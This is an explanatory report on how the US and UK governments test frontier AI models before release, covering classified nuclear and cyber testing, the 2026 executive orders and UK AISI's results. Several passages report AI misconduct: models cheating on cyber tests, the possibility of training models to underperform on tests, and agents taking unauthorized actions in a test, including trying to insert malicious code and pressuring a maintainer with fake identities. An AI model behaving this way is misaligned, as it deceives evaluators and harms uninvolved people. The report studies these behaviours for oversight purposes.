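A short test is better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model that breaks into a practice network clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. Both institutes warned in 2024 that users would have more time and would probably discover better techniques. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so a well-funded attacker might get more out of the same model.

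The depth of access also matters. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online commentary on UK AISI's test of the earlier Sonnet in June 2024, argued that the testers seemed to have only shallow access and might have missed dangers that users would find later. It contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down a model's safety filters. This objection is weaker now that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, though the companies still control what the center sees.

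Without a threshold for danger, the testers could report that one model scored higher than another but not that it was too dangerous to release. Arguably, others should make that decision, because NIST is a measurement agency and how much risk the public should accept is a political question. Nobody else in the government set a threshold either, so each developer compared the results with its own limits.

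The tests have led to better safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave both institutes several early versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 from jailbreaks. Government testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its defenses. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

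Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative. But the companies admit specific weaknesses, which makes the accounts more believable than general praise for a partnership would be.

No developer is publicly known to have delayed or canceled a release because of the institute's results. Even the government's restriction on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 followed a warning from Amazon, and according to Anthropic, CAISI thought well of their safeguards. Most of the center's evaluations remain unpublished, so a private warning may have delayed a release without outsiders knowing. The company would have little reason to announce the delay, and the center has no duty to.

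## Classified testing by the security agencies

CAISI could publish more of its findings if officials let it, but tests on nuclear weapons and some kinds of cyber attack can't be made public because the questions themselves are secret. In October 2024, Biden divided the classified testing among several agencies in NSM-25, with deadlines that mostly fell after he left office. In June 2026, Trump replaced that plan with a narrower one that focuses on cyber attacks and gives the main role to the NSA.

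### Why some tests have to be secret

To find out whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, testers have to ask about the steps that physics textbooks leave out, since anyone can read the textbooks. A foreign weapons program could learn from a list of those questions which problems matter most, and it would learn even more from the answer key. A model's correct answer may itself be "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so the testers need security clearances and a secure computer to run the model on.

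A company can do only part of this testing itself. In its December 2024 safety report on o1, OpenAI said it had used only unclassified information to test for nuclear risks, and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Energy Department.

Cyber tests raise a similar problem. The most realistic test of a model's hacking ability is whether it can exploit flaws that nobody has fixed, and intelligence agencies keep some of those flaws secret for their own use. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

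Realistic tests for biological weapons can look like weapons research, which an international treaty bans. In NSM-25, Biden told the officials planning such tests to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for an offensive program.

Officials can still publish a good deal about a sensitive test without revealing how to repeat it. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that safeguards had failed on four popular chatbots, which gave its staff largely viable information for terrorist attacks. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the GAO withheld the prompts, the "recipes" and which model had received which scenario.

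### Who was to test what under NSM-25

Section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out how Biden divided the work. Developers would take part voluntarily.

| Agency | Task | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI | Test for cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks; act as the main contact with companies | Unclassified |
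| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Test how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | Classified |
| NNSA, for the Energy Department | Test for nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified |
| Energy, Homeland Security and US AISI | Write a roadmap for future chemical and biological tests | Planning for classified tests |

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023, mainly to protect AI systems used by the military and its contractors. Measuring a model's ability to attack other people's computers was a different job. The center has since been renamed the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, and its NSA page still describes mostly protective work. The page defines the center's subject as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

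Biden gave NNSA the most detailed instructions. It was to build regularly updated automated tests, a way for experts to question models by hand, and the technical and legal means to move a company's model quickly into a government facility. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve their performance. Anyone who stole the weights could make such changes, so testing only the unmodified model would understate the risk.

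#### How results were to flow back

An agency that tested a model had to share the results with US AISI within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would discuss the results of its own tests with the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer before the model's release. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally deliver the warning and any recommendations to the developer.

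The president was to receive reports on the testing at least once a year. The institute would report what its assessments had found, whether the developer had needed to fix anything, and whether any fixes had worked. The Energy Department would report separately on nuclear risks and on whether anyone needed to take corrective action.

This design was sensible because a company would have one office to contact and the institute would see results from every subject. But it put a small NIST office at the center of a classified system, and some of its staff would need clearances to read what the other agencies sent.

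### What the agencies did before and after the deadlines

Some of the work predated NSM-25. Executive Order 14110 had required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office sent its report to Biden in April 2024 and published it in June.

The office concluded that AI could change how easy such attacks are to carry out and how likely they are to succeed. It was especially concerned that gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security could become more dangerous as AI tools spread. It also found that AI could help detect and respond to attacks. The office based these conclusions on consultations with experts rather than measurements of any particular model, so they mainly supported the case for testing.

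On November 20, 2024, four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, the Commerce Department announced the TRAINS taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. US AISI chaired it. The members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. Together they were to develop new tests and run assessments and red-teaming exercises.

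The agencies kept TRAINS after the change of president, but it has published little about its findings, so it is unclear how much they used it. CAISI's 2026 agreements on classified testing took the center beyond the unclassified role that Biden had given it.

#### The dates fell to Trump

The earliest deadline for any of the testing tasks in section 3.3 was 120 days after October 24, 2024. That fell on February 21, 2025, a month after Trump took office.

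| Due date | Task | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | NSA develops rapid classified cyber tests | Unclear |
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | NNSA seeks to develop rapid nuclear and radiological tests | NNSA was already testing Anthropic's models |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | US AISI pursues tests of at least two unreleased models | Done in 2024, counting a test that finished before the memorandum |
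| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | US AISI issues guidance on testing and managing risks | Second draft in January 2025 |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Energy completes initial nuclear evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it | NNSA's work with Anthropic continued, but the evaluation dates are not public |
| May 22, 2025 (210 days) | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Unclear |
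| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | First annual reports to the president; Energy starts a pilot project for chemical and biological tests | Unclear |

Trump had left NSM-25 in force, so its instructions to the agencies still applied. The agencies probably felt less pressure to follow them, because the reports were supposed to go through the national security adviser, whose staff Trump cut sharply that spring.

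An agency could have finished any of the unclear tasks in secret, since the roadmap and annual reports were for officials and nobody had to publish them. The NSA's task is the most doubtful, because in June 2026 Trump ordered the agency to help "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. That order would have been mostly redundant if the NSA had built a good process in early 2025, though the agency may have had tests that were too weak for the models of 2026.

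### NNSA's tests of Claude and the nuclear classifier

The best-documented classified testing is NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began before NSM-25. Anthropic says its formal partnership with the agency began in February 2024. In November 2024, it disclosed that NNSA experts had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment since April to see whether people could use the model to get dangerous nuclear information. The experts then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

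The results are secret, even from much of Anthropic. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, the company explained that NNSA gives it only high-level measurements and guidance. A developer that learns its model did badly on a nuclear test, but not which questions the model answered, has to guess what to fix.

NNSA's experts could not share classified test questions, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its customers' conversations. In August 2025, the two announced a partial solution, a classifier for conversations about nuclear topics. NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one, such as one about reactors or cancer treatment, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic use it. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial conversations, which both sides used to refine and test the classifier.

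In the preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the conversations about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96%, which implies that roughly three quarters of the test conversations were dangerous.

Real traffic is very different from the test conversations, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Staff would then get about a thousand false alarms for every real case. A few hundred test conversations cannot rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, so the lack of false alarms in the test was encouraging but not conclusive.

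Anthropic reported some false alarms after it began using the classifier on Claude, including on conversations about news from the Middle East. It also said the classifier caught prompts from its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. The company planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar.

The classifier is a practical result of classified testing, and a better one than a secret report would have been. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published findings on how dangerous Claude was without it. The classifier also protects only models that people use through a company's servers, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

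### Protecting developers from espionage

Testing a model's nuclear knowledge does little good if a foreign government can steal the model. In section 3.2 of NSM-25, Biden told the security agencies to help prevent such theft.

NSC staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, to help agencies better identify foreign threats to American AI and chip companies. The deadline was January 22, 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration. By April 22, intelligence officials were to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. The interagency committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques, algorithmic improvements or what Biden called "critical technical artifacts", meaning things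 that would make a powerful model much cheaper to copy or use.

Most of this work involved monitoring for threats. Biden imposed no security standard on the companies. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to officials how they protected their model weights, but that requirement ended before the April deadline.

Trump's replacement memorandum offers companies more direct help. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to set up partnerships with willing companies. The government may share intelligence about attackers, help vet employees, run joint red-team exercises and improve the security of data centers. One purpose is to prevent malicious distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The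 2026 memorandum is arguably stronger on espionage than the one it replaced, though companies can decline the help.

The Congressional Research Service warns that closer cooperation could also attract attackers, because federal systems would collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats.

### The replacement of June 2026

On June 2, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which covers the testing of new models before release. Three days later, he issued NSPM-11, which is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster.

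#### How a review works under Executive Order 14409

The order's text, which the White House published in the Federal Register, provides for a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is above a classified threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
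4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defenses.

All of this is voluntary. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a company might give the government access well before the public gets the model. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 the most significant change in the final version and a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation. Biden had set the same limit for the Energy Department's initial nuclear evaluations, so 30 days isn't absurdly short for a first look.

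Trump also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Testing alone is not enough, because a model that finds thousands of flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

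#### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Trump told agencies to buy from several companies and to ensure that no supplier could disable or change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate these policies.

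The contract provisions bear on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and also complicate the testing. The government was asking companies to volunteer unreleased models to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, and that department had declared Anthropic, one of the leading developers, a supply chain risk.

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the director of national intelligence and the NSA, through the defense secretary, until October 3, 2026 to submit standard methods for evaluating AI systems that the security agencies use themselves. The agencies need to know whether a product works reliably and obeys its operators, while Biden's testers were examining what outsiders could do with it. Biden had separated the two kinds of testing in NSM-25 and left the evaluation of products to the agencies buying them.

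| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | Orders of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | NSA builds classified tests, section 3.3(f)(ii) | Classified benchmark and threshold; NSA's director designates models, EO section 3(a) |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | NNSA tests and reports each year, 3.3(f)(iii) | No equivalent task |
| Chemical and biological tests | Roadmap and pilot project, 3.3(g) | No equivalent task |
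| Models acting on their own | US AISI tests for it before release, 3.3(e)(i) | Research on reliable and controllable systems for government use, NSPM-11 section 5(d) |
| Contact with companies | US AISI, 3.3(c) | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the framework; NIST has a consulting role, EO section 3 |
| Access before release | Voluntary, with no set period | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners, EO section 3(b) |
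| Sharing results | With US AISI within 30 days, and with the president each year, 3.3(e)–(f) | With developers and researchers "as appropriate", EO section 3(a) |
| Espionage | Intelligence review, supply chain list and investment screening, 3.2 | Partnerships to secure companies, NSPM-11 section 4(c) |
| Civil liberties | Detailed framework for agencies' own use of AI, 4.2 | General principles, with a new governance policy to follow, NSPM-11 sections 2(d) and 3(c) |

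An agency can keep doing work that no longer appears in a presidential memorandum. NNSA's authority over nuclear secrets comes from statute, and the 2025 AI Action Plan still tells CAISI to work with other agencies on weapons risks. According to NIST, CAISI is also still industry's primary contact for testing, so a developer with a new model has two offices to approach. Trump's order doesn't explain how the two offices relate. However, the deadlines and annual reports for nuclear, chemical and biological testing are gone, so a president no longer has the easiest way to notice if nobody is doing the testing.

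### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1, 2026 to design the voluntary framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said it was complete by the deadline but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it.

On August 4, White House staff went over the AI model evaluation framework with industry. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees.

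Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports, citing three sources, that only participating companies would get the framework's details. The framework is expected to set the rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and intellectual property while the government has a company's model. Semafor reported that it would probably resemble evaluations already under way. The government had worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

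Later in August, the White House told developers that the program would not cover open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). This is a large gap because early testing is most valuable for these models, since nobody can recall open weights after release. However, many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA.

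Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference that month that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that federal agencies were sued and that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, criticized the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that also wanted the text released.

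The White House had still not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions about which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It still appears to be unpublished as of early December.

### Secrecy and speed against outside scrutiny

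#### The NSA as judge

The NSA helps build the benchmark, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. Mingyan Liu argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. She proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The NSA and other cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

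Her proposal would deal with technical errors better than with political pressure. Several of these centers get much of their work from the Defense Department, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of OpenAI.

The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. According to a *New York Times* report cited by Defense One, it has been experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Few organizations know more about whether a cyber tool is dangerous, and this experience should improve the agency's tests. But the agency could also be tempted to delay wider access to a model it finds useful, or to keep quiet about a flaw the model has found. Because the testing program is voluntary, it depends on companies trusting the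 agency not to do either.

Hickok points out that Trump's order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role. She also expects that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will not learn the test results for the models they would have to defend against.

Some critics underrate the case for a secret threshold. When BIS published its chip thresholds in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 to fall just under one of them. A developer that knew the exact cyber threshold could likewise design a model to fall just below it, or train the model to do badly on the test. Secrecy makes that harder, though a developer could learn roughly where the threshold is by submitting several models.

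That argument applies to the benchmark but not to the rest of the framework. Trump's order calls for a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be secret. Publishing how long a review lasts, what the government may do with a model or how it protects trade secrets would not help anyone attack a power grid. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in an X post quoted by Forlini that the government could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

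Secrecy about the choice of trusted partners is even harder to justify. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not know who the partners are or how the government chose them. Early access to a powerful model could give a bank or a software company an advantage over its competitors, as well as better defenses. Liu suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. This would make favoritism easier to spot without affecting the classified tests.

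#### Cyber before everything else

The NSA's threshold measures only cyber ability, so a model could give a novice substantial help with a pathogen and still fall below it. A general-purpose model that is excellent at biology will often be good at hacking too, so it may meet the threshold anyway. A specialized biological model would not qualify this way, because it would lack the hacking ability. Even when a general-purpose model qualifies, the order does not require anyone to test its knowledge of biology during the 30 days.

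The administration had reasons to start with cyber. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and was expanding access from roughly 50 organizations to 200 by the day Trump signed the order. Officials could see the model finding serious flaws in real software, while the evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Cyber tests are also quicker to build and score because a program can check whether an attack worked, whereas nobody can safely check whether a model's recipe for a pathogen works.

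Those are good reasons to start with cyber threats, but they don't explain why the June orders set no date for anything else. The bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would partly fill this gap by making the NSA's mandatory reviews cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, according to MeriTalk. It would also let a company go ahead if the government missed its deadline, which should encourage the agency to hire enough testers.

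The other omission is models that escape their operators' control. In NSM-25, Biden had told US AISI to test whether a model could carry out malicious behavior autonomously. The 2026 benchmark would probably measure some of the skills involved, such as breaking into other computers, but not whether a model would use them without permission. Through the September accord, the administration has left that question mostly to the developers. On December 3, the companies that signed the accord agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would check that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA.

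#### The civil liberties framework

When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he also rescinded the guidance associated with it, most importantly the framework for the security agencies' own use of AI. Among other things, the framework had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, and from removing human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, agencies had to weigh benefits against risks, test the system, reduce unlawful bias and train the people operating it. They also had to keep an annual inventory of such uses and protect whistleblowers.

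In NSPM-11, Trump bars the security agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls this lip service because it tells agencies little about how to comply. Judging by the memorandum's text alone, the criticism is fair, since unlawful surveillance is already illegal. An AI inventory, by contrast, would give inspectors something to check.

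The administration argues that Biden's requirements slowed agencies down while competitors moved ahead. A review before each high-impact use does take time, and soldiers can suffer when a useful tool arrives late. But Biden also allowed waivers when a requirement would interfere with a critical mission.

Trump ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, due on September 3, 2026. It is supposed to follow M-25-21, the budget office's reduced rules for civilian agencies, as far as appropriate. How much protection has been lost at the security agencies depends largely on that policy and on a classified annex due the same day.

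## The UK institute and the international network

The United States splits the testing of frontier models between a small civilian center and the NSA, while Britain gives most of this work to one office, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI has no more legal power over developers than the American center, but it has several times the funding and closer ties to intelligence officials, and it has published much more.

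### From a taskforce to a permanent institute

In April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The technology investor Ian Hogarth led the taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Its advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and Paul Christiano, later head of AI safety at the US institute.

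Sunak announced on October 26, 2023 that Britain would set up a permanent AI Safety Institute, arguing that companies should not "mark their own homework". The taskforce became the institute a week later, at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety there. The signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation and the difficulty of keeping advanced models under human control.

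The Biden administration announced its own institute that week, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as one model and traces it mainly to Britain. All three were technical government bodies that focused on testing advanced AI and had no power to regulate it.

In April 2024, many developers had still not let the British institute examine their best models before release. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. The two governments signed a partnership that month, which led to joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year.

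### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The risks he listed were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

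The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. Critics of algorithmic discrimination therefore lost a possible ally, although the institute had never done much work on the subject.

Most of the institute's other research continued after the name change, which narrowed ministers' promises more than the researchers' work. In December 2025, the institute's staff published a study in *Science* on political persuasion, which found that training models to be more persuasive also made them less accurate. They have also studied how people use chatbots for emotional support and whether models tell users what they want to hear. Work on models that escape human control continued too, and in February 2026 AISI announced 60 grants for research on alignment, which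 aims to make models reliably do what people intend.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, abolished the technology department that July. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

### The two offices compared

| | UK AISI | US center (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
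| Legal powers over developers | None | None |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Pay | Civil service pay plus a technical allowance, with advertised packages of up to about £145,000 | Federal scales, which for most staff stop a little below $200,000 |
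| Links to intelligence services | A former GCHQ official became interim director in 2025; joint work with GCHQ's cyber security center | Joint work with the NSA, which controls the classified cyber tests |
| Publications | Frequent reports on leading American and Chinese models | General guidance and assessments of Chinese models; no full report on an American model since 2024 |

#### Money and pay

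The British budget and staffing figures come from *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column in Mint. Press accounts differ on the size of the funding gap, probably because of the American loan. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and gives a ratio of eight to one, while Transformer counts it and puts British funding at almost six times American funding.

The funding gap between the UK institute and the American center is likely to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the extra £120 million as funding for testing new systems and developing technical standards. It does not give a period for the spending, but the sum exceeds a decade of the American center's regular funding.

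Part of the explanation is constitutional. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass its budget, so a prime minister who wants a testing institute can fund one. Biden had to ask Congress, which did not grant the increase he wanted. Prime ministers of both main parties have also treated the institute as a way for Britain, which has few frontier developers, to influence the technology.

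Pay is a limited explanation for the difference in recruiting between the British and American institutes, since the top advertised salaries are roughly the same in the two countries. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the American center had trouble recruiting because testers could easily earn more elsewhere. Testers in London can easily earn more elsewhere too, and many of the British staff took pay cuts to join, according to Mint. The British institute has been able to offer more posts, more computing power for research and a more secure future than the American center.

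#### GCHQ and the center of government

In September 2025, Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. GCHQ had influence before he was appointed and before the institute was renamed, as Keast-Butler's seat on the 2023 advisory board shows. The institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises businesses and the public on cyber defense. When testers find that models have become better at hacking, the NCSC can use the result to advise companies.

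Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, these connections give the institute more influence across government than its American counterpart has. This is plausible, though better funding could also explain much of the difference.

For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly with officials and companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published more under Beaumont, despite his background in intelligence, while White House officials were telling the American center to stop publishing its assessments.

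CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report in *The Information* that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The Commerce Department would keep the center. Burnham, by contrast, moved his whole institute, and a minister confirmed the move in Parliament, so legislators at least know who is responsible for the institute.

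### What the larger office produced

#### The trends report

In December 2025, the UK institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The report is meant to show how fast AI abilities are changing. It does not rank companies or name the models behind most of its results.

One experiment tested whether a model helped people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, a task with both medical and dangerous uses. Some participants used frontier models, while others had only the internet. Graders scored the instructions out of 10, and a score below 5 meant something essential was missing. Staff also tried a selection of AI-written instructions in a real laboratory to check that the scores were valid.

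The participants with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, then slightly more than half would have succeeded with AI. This is much better evidence of uplift than the multiple-choice questions that US AISI used in 2024, because it compares people with and without AI. But the study measured only the written instructions, and a novice with good instructions can still fail in the lab.

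Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier, at least for some kinds of malicious request. However, the testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined.

#### The tests of Mythos

In April 2026, the institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, the model whose hacking ability alarmed American officials that spring. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

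Those challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also tested Mythos on the 32-step network attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Anthropic then supplied a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten attempts. Test results for one version can therefore be out of date before the model's public release.

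UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, places these results in a longer trend. Staff estimated how long a human expert would take to complete each of a set of hacking tasks, and timed experts on more than a third of them. They then calculated the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

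The direction of progress is clearer than its speed. Only six tasks took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the full extent of its ability. Staff also gave the models a small computing allowance to keep scores comparable, which understates what an attacker with more money could do. On the other hand, the simulated networks had no defenders, so the results may overstate what the models could do against defended networks. In July, the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

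#### The institute's own incident

Later that month, AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Staff had given the agents access to the open internet, with some of the developers' safety filters switched off, to see the models' full abilities. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that staff cataloged, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

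In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm. It also admits that nobody was monitoring the test with tools designed to catch such behavior, and that the institute had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

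An institute that tests the most capable models with their safeguards off needs containment at least as good as the developers', which more funding does not guarantee. The disclosure was still useful because other testers had been using similar settings and could change them.

### Testing models made in another country

The British institute appears to have had better access to American models than its formal powers would suggest. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was one of only a few organizations to see both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, in their published safety information on those models and GPT-5.6 respectively, credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American center with none. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive,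 because companies choose whom to credit and American findings may have stayed secret.

That access proved fragile in September, when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers, a decision that may not have been entirely its own. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the Trump administration blocked all testing bodies outside the United States. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

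On October 12, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The international network

At the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network of safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They wanted their technical work to be compatible, so that a developer would not face a different test in every country.

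The network first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, with the United States as chair. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy were not among the initial members. Several of the member organizations were institutes only in a loose sense.

| Member | Body | What kind of body it is | "Safety" in its name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Unit of the industry department | Yes |
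| Britain | AI Security Institute | Government research and testing office | No |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Unit of the industry department, with an outside research partner | Yes |
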